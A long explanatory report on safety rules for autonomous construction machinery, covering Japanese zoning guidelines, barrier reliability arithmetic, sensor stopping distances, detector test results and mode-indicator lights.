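The contractor must mark the boundaries so that people can recognise them, except where a boundary can't work, such as at a truck entrance. It must also fix the order in which machines enter and leave, and tell everyone concerned before any change of area. The 2023 guideline added a check worth keeping, in which the crew compares the boundary in the machine's software with the one on the ground before starting.

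The clearest sign of MLIT's confidence in separation is that it makes detecting people optional, recommending only that contractors consider whether they need it. By contrast, it requires an emergency stop and an automatic stop when the machine loses contact with the system managing it.

### One truck, one load

The relay area exists because soil has to leave the site, usually in a truck with a driver. MLIT tried the rules on a water tunnel at Ishioka, where the contractor Hazama Ando laid out unmanned and relay areas and uses an autonomous Kobelco excavator to load spoil into ordinary dump trucks. Under the rules, one load would go roughly as follows.

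Before work starts, the system sets the excavator's position and posture. The truck arrives through the manned area and waits its turn. When the way is clear, the driver passes through the gap in the boundary and stops in the relay area, inside the excavator's working range. There, the driver depends on the steel cab, the accuracy of the excavator's dumping and the rule against getting out for protection.

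Suppose a lump of clay catches on the tailgate while the excavator is filling a truck. A driver working with a familiar operator might wave, climb down and knock it off. Here the driver has to pull out into the manned area before doing that. A Japanese warehouse that uses driverless forklifts described the same arrangement to the panel, in which the driver secures the load only after the forklift has finished loading the truck. The warehouse also marks the forklift's working area with lines and gives workers a place to wait.

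Once the truck has left, the relay area is empty again and the next truck can enter.

This cycle has two weak points. Drivers climb down by habit, and one who is making a single delivery and has never seen the excavator before is the most likely to forget to stay in the cab. Someone on foot could also follow a truck through the entrance, hidden from the excavator by the truck. An interlocked gate, which halts the machine when anything unauthorized passes through, would help with the second problem. MLIT's guideline suggested such gates, along with entry records and a rule that only trained workers may go in.

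The arrangement also works in reverse. On a dam built to hold back sediment at the volcano Asama, a person sits in the excavator and the autonomous carrier drives up to be filled. This fits poorly with MLIT's definition of the relay area as ground that manned machines enter temporarily, because the excavator loads there all day.

Both camps let autonomous excavators load trucks with drivers in them, as Bedrock's machines and the one at Ishioka do, but they disagree about whether people on foot should share the ground with the machines.

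### What the field tests and site trials showed

MLIT based Version 1.0 on 17 field tests that companies ran from October 2023. In MLIT's summary, 16 of the 17 testers described how they divided the ground, and 11 described what their machines or cameras could detect. One unmanned area measured 20 by 20 metres and another 50 by 50. Four testers included a mixed area, in one case a 10-metre square beside a 30-metre unmanned square.

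Twelve of the 17 marked their boundaries with traffic cones, usually together with cameras or satellite positioning. In the 2023 guideline's terms, a cone is a visual boundary, which shows people where to stop but does not physically stop them. That is enough for a test with a trained crew, but on a working site the zone depends on people paying attention.

The contractor Fujita and two Sumitomo companies fitted a remote-controlled excavator with a sensor that detects reflective material and ringed the working area with reflective cones. According to MLIT, the excavator stops about 2.5 metres short of a cone, so the testers set no buffer. They noted that the reflectors needed a larger surface and better positioning. Cones are far quicker to move than a fence, so this is the most promising way to deal with a working area that shifts daily.

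The cone system still has two limits. The cones restrain the machine only while its sensor and controls work, whereas a buffer also allows for their failure. The cones also don't keep people out, so the testers posted a lookout with a stop button. Version 1.0 doesn't require a buffer where there are strong fences, obstacles or terrain, but cones don't qualify, so a contractor would have to show that the system reduces risk as much as a buffer would.

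In fiscal 2024, MLIT tried the rules on four of its own projects: Ishioka, Asama, the embankment at Naruse Dam, and the dam's quarry, where 55-tonne-class driverless trucks carry rock along a 400-metre route. The contractors answered a questionnaire and gave interviews, and officials visited some of the sites. MLIT reports that the sites had separate manned and unmanned areas, with barricades around the areas closed to people. To prevent contact, they used site rules and sensors, including laser scanners and a system in which workers carry electronic tags. MLIT concluded that the sites broadly followed the rules it was testing.

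That finding shows only that contractors can work this way on a real project. The published results don't include counts of stops, near misses or people entering the zones, so they can't show how well the zones worked. Two of the four projects were also at the same mountain dam, where keeping people out is easier than on almost any other site.

The trials led MLIT to issue Version 2.0 of the rules in the same fiscal year, which ended in March 2025. Version 1.0 concentrated on assessing risks at the site. The revision added a separate assessment by the machine's manufacturer at the design stage. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, reduce them and pass on information about any that remain, so that a contractor deciding how wide to make a buffer knows what the machine might do. MLIT said it planned to apply the new version to its own autonomous projects from the following year.

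### Four cases, and why five metres is not a zone

MLIT's rules govern unmanned areas on construction sites. The labour ministry's panel considered the wider question, including what to do when people and machines mix. According to MLIT, the cabinet ordered the work in 2025 after hearing that firms were hesitating to use autonomous machines because nobody could tell them which measures would satisfy their safety duties. The panel met eight times and published its interim report on June 29, 2026.

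The panel sorted the possibilities into four cases by whether the plan assumes people and machines will share an area or reserves it for machines, and by whether the machine controls itself or a person drives it from elsewhere. The measures below come partly from the labour ministry's summary of the report.

| | Autonomous operation | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed work | The machine detects people all around it and slows or stops without human help. Supervisors and nearby workers can also stop it. | The driver needs a good enough link to see and to talk with nearby workers. The machine stops if the link fails. |
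| Controlled zone | The same kinds of measure, relaxed as entry becomes less likely. | The same kinds of measure, relaxed as entry becomes less likely. |

A controlled zone is an area where only machines work and people enter only when there is trouble. The panel expects it to stay in the same place for a period such as a working day. The contractor can redraw it the next morning, or lift it for part of the day, when the area counts as mixed work. Whoever carries out the work should choose the zone at the planning stage, when deciding whether to use autonomous machines.

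The panel explicitly excluded areas that move with the machine, such as "within five metres of the machine", from what counts as a zone. Its only stated reason is that a zone has to stay put, but the exclusion seems sound. A moving area can't be fenced, a surveyor standing still can end up inside it, and only the machine's own detection enforces it. Calling it a zone would mean counting the sensor twice, as both the barrier and the backup.

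Under Bedrock's method, an excavator works without barriers and stops when someone comes close, so it has such a moving circle around it. Under the panel's definitions, this is mixed work, which is subject to the strictest requirements however large the circle is.

The relay area fits the scheme less well, because a controlled zone is for machines alone and the relay area has a truck driver under the excavator's bucket. A contractor could treat the relay area as an area of mixed work at the edge of the zone, which would mean setting stricter requirements for the excavator's sensors there than those in Version 1.0.

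Separating people and machines by time may matter as much as separating them by space, and the contractors' federation asked for rules on both. A site could close its earthworks to people from six in the evening, let the machines dig until morning and then reopen the ground to the pipe crew, with no fence to move during the day. The panel also notes that fewer people are likely to wander in at night, which can count towards the assessment. This only works if the machines can run safely in the dark, and Bedrock, for example, had not started night work by late summer 2026.

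### How good is the barrier?

Drawing a line on the ground doesn't make a zone safe. For the panel, what matters is how reliably the zone keeps people out and the machine in. It therefore assesses the zone before it relaxes any other measure, and the assessment of risk is a multiplication:

risk = chance of entry × chance of an accident × severity

"Entry" covers both a person walking in and a machine breaking out. The chance that a person gets in depends on the barrier and on the surroundings, including the terrain, the time of day and how many people live or pass nearby. The chance of a breakout depends on how likely a fault is to carry the machine over the boundary, given its weight and speed, and on the barrier meant to stop it. The panel calls the barrier factor "reliability" in both cases, but it is best read as the barrier's chance of failing, because otherwise a better fence would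 increase the risk.

Barriers can be physical, such as fences and empty strips, or electronic, such as a laser beam that triggers the machine's emergency stop. They can also rely on people, through lookouts, signs and training. The panel allows combinations of these and gives no numbers for any of them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Once per shift, someone strays towards the zone. The fence fails to stop one stray in 50, and a sensor that should halt the machine fails one time in 100. Over 250 shifts there are 250 approaches, five entries and 0.05 entries in which the machine keeps working. Taking away one layer at a time gives this:

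| Protection | Entries a year | Entries with the machine still working | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and sensor stop | 5 | 0.05 | Once in 20 years |
| Sensor stop only | 250 | 2.5 | Every five months |
| Fence only | 5 | 5 | Every ten weeks |
| Neither | 250 | 250 | Every shift |

The fence stops 98% of people who stray, and the sensor catches 99% of those who get past it, but either one alone leaves several unprotected entries a year, or nearly that many.

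The figures are also sensitive to their assumptions. If the crew leaves a gap in the fence on ten shifts a year and the stray walks through it each time, those shifts add 0.1 unprotected entries, twice the total for the rest of the year. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the fence and the sensor fail independently, which may not be true in dust. If a tenth of the entries happen in dust so thick that the sensor fails half the time, the yearly figure rises from 0.05 to about 0.3.

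Even 0.05 unprotected entries a year may be too many. Not every entry causes an injury, because the person may leave before the machine swings. A pessimistic assumption is that one entry in 20 ends in contact and every contact kills. If five people normally work near the zone, each then faces a risk of one death per 2,000 years of work, or 50 per 100,000 workers a year. That is about a hundred times the American average for construction deaths on foot, though that average covers the whole industry.

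The panel says a contractor may be able to rely on the zone alone, but only if the zone is so reliable that the remaining risk is tolerable. Someone independent of the contractor must assess the zone. The panel also wants outside assessment considered in other cases, and says that setting the required levels will take field data.

If there were no fence and people worked near the machine all day, there might be 40 approaches per shift instead of one, or 10,000 a year. A sensor stop that still failed one time in 100 would leave 100 of those approaches unprotected. To bring that number back down to 0.05 a year, it could fail only once in 200,000 approaches. Workers would provide some of the protection themselves, since people who work beside a machine every day learn to keep clear of it and can carry stop buttons. Even so, a sensor stop that is reliable enough to back up a fence is far from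 reliable enough to replace it.

A developer could test such a claim much sooner than it could show a lower death rate, because approaches are so common. By the rule of thumb used earlier for deaths, 600,000 approaches in a row without a failure would support a rate below one in 200,000. At 40 approaches a shift, 60 machines would reach that total in a year, and Bedrock is aiming for more than 60 machines in commercial operation by 2027. But a machine can't record the people it fails to notice, so someone would have to check its log against separate cameras. The count would be most credible if that person didn't work for the company selling the machine.

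## Can a machine detect a person and stop in time?

Where people and autonomous machines share a work area without a fence between them, a sensor-triggered stop must halt the machine before contact on nearly every approach. A sensor detects the person, software recognises them, a controller selects a response, the command reaches the brakes or hydraulic valves, and the machine slows to a stop. Each step takes time, during which the machine and the person are usually both moving.

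### From sensor to standstill

Imagine a roller compacting the base of a new road when a surveyor walks out from behind a parked truck.

Cameras give software the most detail, such as the outline of a body or the colour of a jacket, but they need light and a clean lens, and a single camera measures distance poorly. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It works at night and can locate an object to within a few centimetres, but dust and rain also reflect the pulses. Radar works well in dust but gives a coarse picture, so a steel container's much stronger echo can hide a person beside it. Electronic tags, which some of MLIT's trial sites used, can reveal a worker hidden from cameras and lidar behind a spoil heap, but not a delivery driver who arrives without one.

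Developers therefore combine sensors. *Development of a Rule-Based Safety Checking System for Autonomous Heavy Construction Equipment* (2024) describes a prototype with several sensors that cover the area all around a machine. It merges their data into a three-dimensional model of the work zone and checks the model for unsafe situations defined in advance. On a simulated road site, the prototype detected the workers around the machine.

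Construction sites differ most from factories in that machines have to tell people from everything else. A factory laser scanner monitors an empty area of floor and stops the robot when anything enters. An excavator that followed this rule would stop for the soil it is digging and the truck it is loading. The usual tool for recognizing people is a learned detector, a program that developers train on thousands of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a person looks like.

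The controller then stops the machine, slows it or lets it carry on. BOMAG's *EMERGENCY BRAKE ASSIST* describes a lidar system for rollers that takes into account an obstacle's distance and speed, the steering angle, and whether the roller is in crab mode, with its drums offset sideways. If a person is already walking out of the roller's path, the system may only reduce speed. This avoids many needless stops but relies on the person not turning back.

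Braking is the last step after a machine detects a person. Under ISO 17757, suppliers should state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and activation of the braking system. The standard also requires brakes and steering to reach safe temperatures and pressures before the machine starts work in autonomous mode, which matters in cold weather.

### Four ways perception fails

ISO 17757 lists four perception failures: missing an object or detecting it late, detecting an object that isn't there, putting a real object in the wrong place, and assigning it to the wrong class. All four can easily happen on a dusty, cluttered site.

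Dust from a passing truck could make the roller detect the surveyor half a second late. If the roller is moving at 6 km/h and the surveyor is walking towards it, the gap between them closes at nearly 3.3 metres a second, so they would be 1.6 metres closer when the roller detects the surveyor. If the dust hangs for three seconds, the roller may detect the surveyor too late to stop.

The detector can also make the opposite mistake and stop the roller when nobody is there, because of a jacket hung on a marker post or a thick plume that returns a body-sized cluster of laser points. Even a very low error rate produces many such stops, because the detector repeats its judgement so often. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 288,000 scans in an eight-hour shift, so a false detection in one of every 10,000 scans would cause about 29 stops. An engineer can filter out most of them by requiring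 three detections in a row, but waiting for two more scans takes a fifth of a second, in which the roller travels about 65 centimetres. False alarms also affect the people who hear them all day, but reducing them this way requires a larger separation distance.

If a branch knocks the sensor mast and turns it by three degrees, a person ten metres away appears half a metre from where they really are. A slewing excavator adds a timing problem, because the sensors turn with the cab. At ten revolutions a minute, a reading of the cab's angle that is a tenth of a second old puts the calculated position of a person ten metres away off by about a metre.

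A machine that detects a person but misclassifies them may still fail to stop, because machines often treat classes differently. *Detection and Tracking of Environmental Sensing System for Construction Machinery Autonomous Operation* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric crawler excavator fitted with a lidar and given separate thresholds for each kind of object. For a worker, the system warns at nine metres and brakes at four. For a mound of soil it only warns, because an excavator has to approach soil to dig it. If the detector mistook a worker bending over a spoil heap for part of the heap, the excavator would not brake.

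### How much room a stop needs

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), standard 13855 on positioning safeguards, defines separation distance for devices such as laser scanners and light curtains. This is the minimum distance from the hazard at which a person must trigger the device for the hazard to cease before they reach it. The 2024 edition added a calculation for mobile machines, where the distance changes as the machine moves.

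The sum is simple enough to do by hand. Call the machine's speed *v*, the person's walking speed *h*, the delay before the brakes take hold *t*, and the braking rate *a*. Braking to a standstill takes *v*/*a* seconds. Until the machine stops, the person keeps walking, which covers *h* × (*t* + *v*/*a*). The machine covers *v* × *t* at full speed during the delay. It then covers *v*²/2*a* while braking, because its average speed during steady braking is half its starting speed. A margin *Z* allows for errors in the measured position. Altogether:

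separation distance = *h* × (*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v* × *t* + *v*²/2*a* + *Z*

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses essentially the same calculation for a robot arm, but adds an allowance for how far a person can reach. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the standard's walking speed as 1.6 metres a second.

If a roller travelling at 6 km/h (1.67 metres a second) has a delay of 0.8 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 0.83 seconds to brake and stops 1.63 seconds after the person comes within range. In that time the person walks 2.6 metres and the roller travels 2.0 metres. Adding a margin of half a metre gives a separation distance of about 5.1 metres.

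The table changes one assumption at a time. All distances are in metres.

| Case | Person's travel | Roller's travel | Margin | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.61 | 2.03 | 0.50 | 5.14 |
| Roller at 3 km/h | 1.95 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 3.29 |
| Delay halved to 0.4 s | 1.97 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 3.83 |
| Loose or wet ground, braking rate halved | 3.95 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 7.17 |
| Person running at 4 m/s | 6.53 | 2.03 | 0.50 | 9.06 |
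| Person standing still | 0 | 2.03 | 0.50 | 2.53 |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance in the first case, so slowing the roller helps less than one might expect. Running makes the largest difference, but ISO 13855 doesn't consider people who run, jump or fall. A supplier would therefore base the stop on a calculation that leaves out a labourer who runs to get out of the rain or stumbles on loose stone.

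In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four learned detectors that watched a factory robot arm through a depth camera, timing the delay from a flash of light to the moment the arm had slowed down. The detectors' longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds for the fastest to 812 for the slowest. The assumed 0.8 seconds is therefore about right for a slow detector on a light electric arm. Hydraulics and heavy brakes probably add to the delay.

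The half-metre margin looks less safe. Bricher and Müller compared the detectors' estimates with markers on a person's body. For the simplest detector, which draws a box around the whole person, they found position errors of up to 77 centimetres in one direction. Some of that is an artefact of the limited set of markers they had to compare with, but errors also grew with distance and passed half a metre beyond about five metres. A roller that needs 5.1 metres to stop would therefore depend on such a camera just where its distance estimates become unreliable. Lidar suits the job better. The braking rate is still an assumption, but it is the easiest one for a contractor to check, by measuring the roller's stopping distance on the actual ground with a tape measure.

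### Why a slewing excavator is harder

An excavator slewing at ten revolutions a minute turns 60 degrees every second, so a bucket ten metres from the centre of rotation moves at about 10.5 metres a second, or 38 km/h. If the machine takes half a second to start braking after a person comes into view and another second to stop, the upper body turns 30 degrees during the delay and another 30 while it slows. In that time the bucket travels roughly ten and a half metres.

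In a truck-loading cycle, suppose the excavator swings 90 degrees from the bank to the truck. It takes one second to reach full speed, covering 30 degrees, then turns at full speed for half a second and brakes for one second, so the whole swing lasts 2.5 seconds. If the sensors detect someone beside the truck one second into the swing, emergency braking begins half a second later, when the excavator would have braked anyway. Detecting the person later than that doesn't stop the excavator any sooner.

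Before it starts to swing, the excavator must check for people in the whole arc and for anyone who could walk into it in time to be hit. A person covers 2.4 metres in a second and a half. With a half-metre margin, the sensors have to find everyone within 12.9 metres of the centre of rotation. That circle is nearly 26 metres across, wider than one of the unmanned areas in MLIT's field tests, which measured 20 metres by 20.

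The counterweight moves more slowly but leaves less room. Three metres behind the centre of rotation, it travels at about three metres a second. It would reach a mechanic standing one metre from its edge, on the side it is turning towards, in about a third of a second, which is less than the delay alone. The machine could protect the mechanic only by not starting the swing.

The easiest remedy is to swing more slowly. At five revolutions a minute and the same braking rate, the excavator sweeps 22.5 degrees instead of 60 before it stops, but a 90-degree swing takes 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. A supplier could have the machine slow down only when someone is near, but it would still have to detect the person.

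### What tests have measured

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest recent test on a real excavator. They recorded almost 58,000 lidar scans in the machines' parking yard, which was laid out to imitate a stockpile and a narrow passage. Conditions included sunshine, cloud and darkness. They labelled 5,500 scans, trained a detector on 4,400 of them and tested it on the other 1,100.

Average precision, a measure out of 100, falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports objects that aren't there. On this measure, the detector scored 84 for trucks and 71 for people, even though the test accepted a much looser fit around a person than around a truck. Four established lidar methods scored between 28 and 68 for people. People matter most for safety but are among the hardest objects to detect, because they are small, change shape as they bend and return few laser points.

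While the excavator was driving, an average of 84% of objects were detected at 2.5 km/h and 82% at 3.8 km/h. These averages combine all object types and come from 20 scans in each condition, so the difference between them means little.

The miss rate of 16 to 18% is per scan, so it can't be compared directly with the limit of one failure in 200,000 approaches that mixed work might need. Someone who walks from the nine-metre warning line to the four-metre braking line takes about three seconds and appears in some 28 scans. If each scan had an independent 18% chance of missing them, the detector would almost never miss them in all 28. In a 35-second recording, the system's predicted positions matched a fresh detection in 318 of 319 scans, which is consistent with it rarely losing someone in plain view for long.

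In practice, however, someone behind a tailgate or crouching in an odd posture is likely to be missed in every scan for as long as they stay there, so a miss rate per scan can't be converted into a miss rate per approach. A useful test would send people towards the machine thousands of times, in different postures, from different directions and in bad weather, and count how often it failed to stop in time. Chen and colleagues say lidar can work in all weather, but they left rain out of their data because it makes the sensor fail.

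Their braking rule has gaps as well. They set the braking distance at six metres for trucks, with the excavator's digging radius in mind, and at four metres for workers. A worker five metres away could therefore be within reach of the arm and trigger only a warning. In their demonstrations, a worker set off the warning and a barricade set off the emergency stop, which stopped both tracks. Stopping the tracks doesn't stop the upper body from turning. They call the system a research prototype, not a safety-certified solution.

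Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested vision-language models for false alarms. These models answer questions about images in ordinary words, and researchers have begun to use them to spot hazards in site photographs. Zhou built 355 pairs of scenes in which only the worker's position changed, from close to an excavator to well clear of it. Zhou then asked two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether each scene was hazardous.

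Qwen raised a false alarm in 74% of the scenes where the worker was well clear, and InternVL in all of them. Both models reacted more to the presence of a worker together with an excavator than to the distance between them. Presence raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as closeness did in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. With the worker removed from the picture, Qwen called only 11% of scenes hazardous. Poor vision and a poor grasp of distance were not the cause, since Zhou could read from the models' internal activity whether the worker was near or far, and both models usually gave the nearer scene of a pair a higher hazard score.

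Zhou then made Qwen's answer depend on its internal reading of the distance. The model correctly passed 58% of safe scenes, up from 36%, without catching fewer dangerous ones. More than four in ten safe scenes would still have set off an alarm. These are small models, and larger ones may well do better. But for anything connected to the brakes, the result favours the older design, in which one program finds the person, another measures the distance and a fixed rule compares it with a threshold. When that design gives a false alarm, an engineer can see which of the three parts was wrong.

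### Small robots and contact

Indoors, a robot that drills ceilings or marks floors works a few steps from people, so it can't stay five metres away from them. CDC's *Transforming Construction* lists four ways that factory guidelines let people and robots work together: the robot stops when it detects someone, it adjusts its speed to how near people are, it limits the force it can exert, or a person guides it by hand. It adds that these methods suit controlled places such as factories and are harder to apply on construction sites.

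*Human-Aware Safe Robot Control and Monitoring System* (2024) tested the second of CDC's methods on a simulated residential construction site. A mobile robot with depth cameras facing in all directions estimated its distance from the closest worker, then stopped, slowed down or continued at full speed based on that distance. The trial shows that the control scheme works when the cameras find the worker. Dust from cutting plasterboard, or a worker half hidden by a stack of boards, would be a harder test for the cameras.

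Force limiting allows contact between a robot and a person but is meant to keep it harmless. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main international standard for industrial robots, incorporates earlier guidance on this method. The guidance sets force and pressure limits for each part of the body, with stricter limits when a robot clamps a hand or an arm against something solid than when it pushes a person who can move away.

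Bricher and Müller worked out how fast a robot arm tightening screws on an engine block could move near each part of the body without exceeding the clamping limits. They pressed the arm against a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. The arm could move at 5 centimetres a second near the head and lower legs, 10 near the hands, chest and upper arms, and 20 near the thighs, compared with its full speed of 160. A robot that always moved slowly enough for the most delicate part of the body took 35 seconds per cycle. One that slowed down only when a laser scanner detected something took 27 seconds, and the best learned detectors, which could tell which part of the body was nearest, cut that to just under 23.

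Those figures apply to one arm and one tool. Pressure is force divided by area, so at the same force a drill bit with a tip of half a square centimetre exerts fifty times the pressure of a 25-square-centimetre pad. A force limit that suits a blunt gripper gives little protection to a worker who puts a hand between a ceiling robot's bit and the concrete.

Contact limits don't scale up to earthmoving machines either. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.6 metres a second has about 38 joules of kinetic energy. A 20-tonne excavator moving at only 0.1 metres a second has 100, and its hydraulics keep pushing after it touches someone, so a machine of that size has to stop before contact.

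### Stopping by hand

ISO 17757 requires each autonomous machine to have a way for a person to stop it from a safe distance. Where a remote supervisor system controls the machines, the supervisor must also have an all-stop that halts every machine under their control. If a risk assessment shows the need, the site must add a separate remote stop, a portable device that halts every machine either within a set range or in the autonomous operating zone. After an all-stop or a remote stop, no machine may move again until an operator acts.

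The all-stop depends on what the supervisor can see, perhaps on a screen in another building. The remote stop lets people nearby stop the machine when they notice something the supervisor might miss, such as a cracking trench wall. ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI*, an industry view, argues that wearable wireless stop buttons should become as essential as hard hats where workers and machines share a zone.

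A stop button is slower than a sensor. If a labourer takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, find the button and press it, and the signal takes another half-second to reach the brakes, the roller at 6 km/h travels about four metres before it stops. The excavator slewing at full speed turns 150 degrees, which is further than a normal swing to a truck. Stop buttons can end a slow failure, such as a dozer drifting towards a pipe crew or an excavator digging past its boundary, but they act too late to protect someone next to the bucket.

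The figures that ISO asks suppliers to document cover only the period from the stop command to the activation of the brakes. A contractor still has to add the time a person takes to react and the distance the machine needs to stop in that day's ground conditions.

### What functional safety demands

A stop is useful only if it works when someone needs it. Functional safety concerns how likely a control system is to fail dangerously, and ISO 17757 requires the safety-related parts of a machine's controls to meet an appropriate level of it. Machinery standards grade these systems either by "performance level", from a to e, or by "safety integrity level", which is numbered. Performance level d, common for industrial robots, permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, which is 500 years for a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year.

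Engineers reach the required reliability by using parts with known failure rates, duplicating the critical ones, having the system check itself for faults, and looking for single causes that could disable both copies at once. Bricher and Müller explain that engineers must also base the separation distance on the system's longest possible response time, including delays from hardware faults and communications. The required level can vary between functions on one machine. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the older robot standard often required level d whatever the robot or task, while the new one sets a level for each function, such as the emergency stop or the speed limit, according to the risk.

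This works well for a stop button. Its job is easy to define, and if it fails, something in it has broken.

### Why a learned detector is hard to certify

A learned detector can overlook a crouching mechanic even when the camera, processor and program all work as designed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes this point about road vehicles. Functional safety analysis under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, covers hardware and software failures but wasn't designed for the limits of a system's performance. AI models can also behave unpredictably in ways that are hard to explain.

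A detector can miss people far more often than its hardware fails. For example, one that misses one approach in 100, on a site with five approaches an hour, overlooks someone every 20 hours on average. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise that it runs on level d hardware, which has less than one dangerous fault in a million hours. The certificate would cover only the computer's reliability and would be almost no guide to the chance of being hit.

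Conventional safety sensors are easier to test because engineers can specify what they must detect. For devices such as light curtains, laser scanners and stereo cameras, ISO 13855 expresses detection capability through a test piece, a physical object that the device must detect anywhere in its zone. A technician can carry the test piece around the edge of the zone and check that the machine stops each time. No single test piece can represent a person, who may be walking, kneeling, carrying a sheet of plywood or lying in a trench with one arm showing. A learned detector can detect the person in the first three cases and miss them in the fourth, and engineers can find this out only by testing.

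Timing raises a similar difficulty. Bricher and Müller ran each detector for five minutes and recorded the longest delay. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors in a laboratory, but a detector could take longer to respond than it did in those five minutes. Chen and colleagues say that research systems built on ROS, the open-source robot software they used, can hardly guarantee response times or fully fail-safe behaviour.

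Updates add to the work, because a learned detector that has been trained on new examples may miss people whom the old version found. If a supplier had used 600,000 approaches to show that a detector fails less than once in 200,000, strictly speaking it would have to repeat the test after each update or argue convincingly that the old evidence still applies. Replaying the recorded approaches through the new version is part of the answer and takes little effort, but it can't reveal failures in situations that weren't recorded.

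Some machines don't have to rely on a learned detector alone. A roller on a flat, empty road base could use the detector to slow down early and a certified laser scanner to stop for any object within the last few metres. If the detector misses a surveyor, the scanner still stops the roller, as long as the scanner's range covers the separation distance at the roller's speed at that moment. This wouldn't suit an excavator, because its bucket works within centimetres of soil all day and the scanner would keep stopping it. The excavator therefore depends most on learned recognition, and it also has the least time to stop.

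ISO last reviewed 17757 in 2024 and kept the 2019 edition as it was.

Built Robotics, an American company whose robots work on solar farms, uses an "8-Layer Safety System" that includes AI-based detection of people and geofences. RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) reports the company's claim that the system has a "100% success rate", with no injuries caused by its robots on dozens of projects. The absence of injuries doesn't measure how well the system detects people, because trained operators manage the robots from a safe distance and the detector may seldom have had anyone to detect. The statement also doesn't include how often people approached the robots or how often the system missed them.

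In June 2026 Built Robotics announced a research partnership with xLAB, a laboratory for safe autonomous systems at the University of Pennsylvania. In GRASP Lab's *Built Robotics and Penn Engineering’s xLAB Partner to Advance Physical AI* (2026), xLAB's head, Rahul Mangharam, says the challenge is the gap between validation in controlled environments and robust performance on real sites. The announcement contains only plans, with no results and no promise of a mathematical proof or a certificate. In the first phase, survey robots will carry Built's detection model around active solar projects, collecting data to improve the model and extend it to other vehicles and tasks.

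Built's chief executive, Noah Ready-Campbell, says the company has refined the model on sites with hundreds of employees spread over thousands of acres. Five hundred people on 2,000 acres, for example, would be one person for every four acres (1.6 hectares), far fewer than on a housing site. The survey robots could still be a good way to measure how often the model misses someone, as long as a person checks the recordings, because a small robot can pass workers thousands of times with little danger to them.

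## How do workers on foot know what a machine will do?

A sensor-triggered stop protects a worker who is already in the machine's way, but workers who know where the machine will go next can keep clear of it. Around ordinary machines, they learn this mostly by watching the driver.

### What a worker learns from a driver

Suppose a labourer wants to walk behind an excavator to fetch a pipe. The labourer looks up at the cab, and the driver looks back and nods. In about a second, the labourer has learned that the driver knows someone is there and will keep the machine still. If the driver is looking the other way or raises a palm, the labourer waits. A change in the engine's sound often means the hydraulics are about to start working.

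When a machine's cab is empty, workers on foot can't rely on eye contact, nods or hand signals. They can still hear a diesel engine, but the sound is a poor guide to whether the machine is about to move. MLIT's rules forbid a driverless machine to start moving merely because someone has started its engine, and they let a machine that has stopped after losing its radio link keep its engine running.

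*Requirements for the Interaction With Highly Automated Construction Site Delivery Trucks* (2022) describes how workers guided delivery trucks in at two large, ordinary construction sites in the German cities of Ulm and Neu-Ulm. A researcher watched each site for about three hours. Workers gestured 15 times, walked along to show the way 13 times and spoke 10 times. They made about two gestures per arriving vehicle.

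The researchers then held a workshop with seven truck drivers, who had an average of 27 years' driving experience. The drivers thought some of the signals they get from workers were poor. One rated only 20 to 40% of the instructions as good, though another thought most workers gestured properly. They complained that workers sometimes wave them back when there isn't enough room, and that small, disorganised sites often have nobody to guide them. Drivers are therefore likely to judge a machine's signals against human ones, which are quick and flexible but sometimes wrong.

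### Lights that show the mode

ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019) requires an autonomous machine to show its operating mode, and recommends a flashing green light for manual mode and a flashing blue light for autonomous mode. The lights must be clear enough for people to recognise the mode from a safe distance.

A green light on a machine with a driver in it ensures that at least one light is always on. Without it, a machine showing no light could be in manual mode or autonomous with a broken blue lamp. A supplier who leaves out the green light must provide another way to diagnose a failed indicator.

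The machine must also show when it is in approach mode. For a mechanic, this is the most useful signal in the standard because it means that the machine won't move unless someone on board acts, whereas a stationary excavator showing a blue light may swing at any moment. But ISO's table recommends no colour for approach mode or remote control, although the standard's definition of a mode indicator includes remote control. Suppliers therefore have to choose their own colours, so a worker may see different ones on different sites. Where local practice doesn't allow green and blue, ISO recommends that all machines on a site follow one consistent scheme.

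MLIT goes further than ISO and requires a status light or something similar in an easily visible place, unless people physically can't get into the work area and the machine's state is visible in some other way. It recommends indicating whether the machine is in autonomous mode, whether someone is operating it remotely, whether the engine is on, whether the radio link is working, and whether there is a fault. It also recommends putting up a notice in workers' break areas to explain the lights. In the trials on its own projects, MLIT found that sites had fitted the lights and explained them on notice boards.

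A notice board only helps people who read it, and five indications are a lot for a delivery driver to learn at the gate. Developers in MLIT's 2024 field tests pointed out that each company uses its own colours and number of lights. According to MLIT, one of them doubted that many people could understand every company's lights. Several wanted common rules for colours and flashing patterns, so that workers who switch systems don't misread the new one.

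One suggestion was to use red, yellow and "blue (green)" lights, which treats blue and green as interchangeable, but ISO's scheme depends on the difference between them. On a site that mixed the two schemes, a green light on one excavator could mean that a person is driving it, while a green light on the next could mean that it is running normally by itself.

MLIT wrote these requirements for sites that keep people out of the machines' area. People on foot depend on such lights most in mixed work, but in March 2026 MLIT still listed safety rules for mixed work as something to consider in future.

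### State, awareness and intention

The blue mode light on an autonomous excavator can prevent confusion about whether the machine is operating autonomously, but it can't help a surveyor decide whether to step forward at a given moment. It flashes all shift, whether the excavator is waiting for a truck or about to swing its bucket across a footpath.

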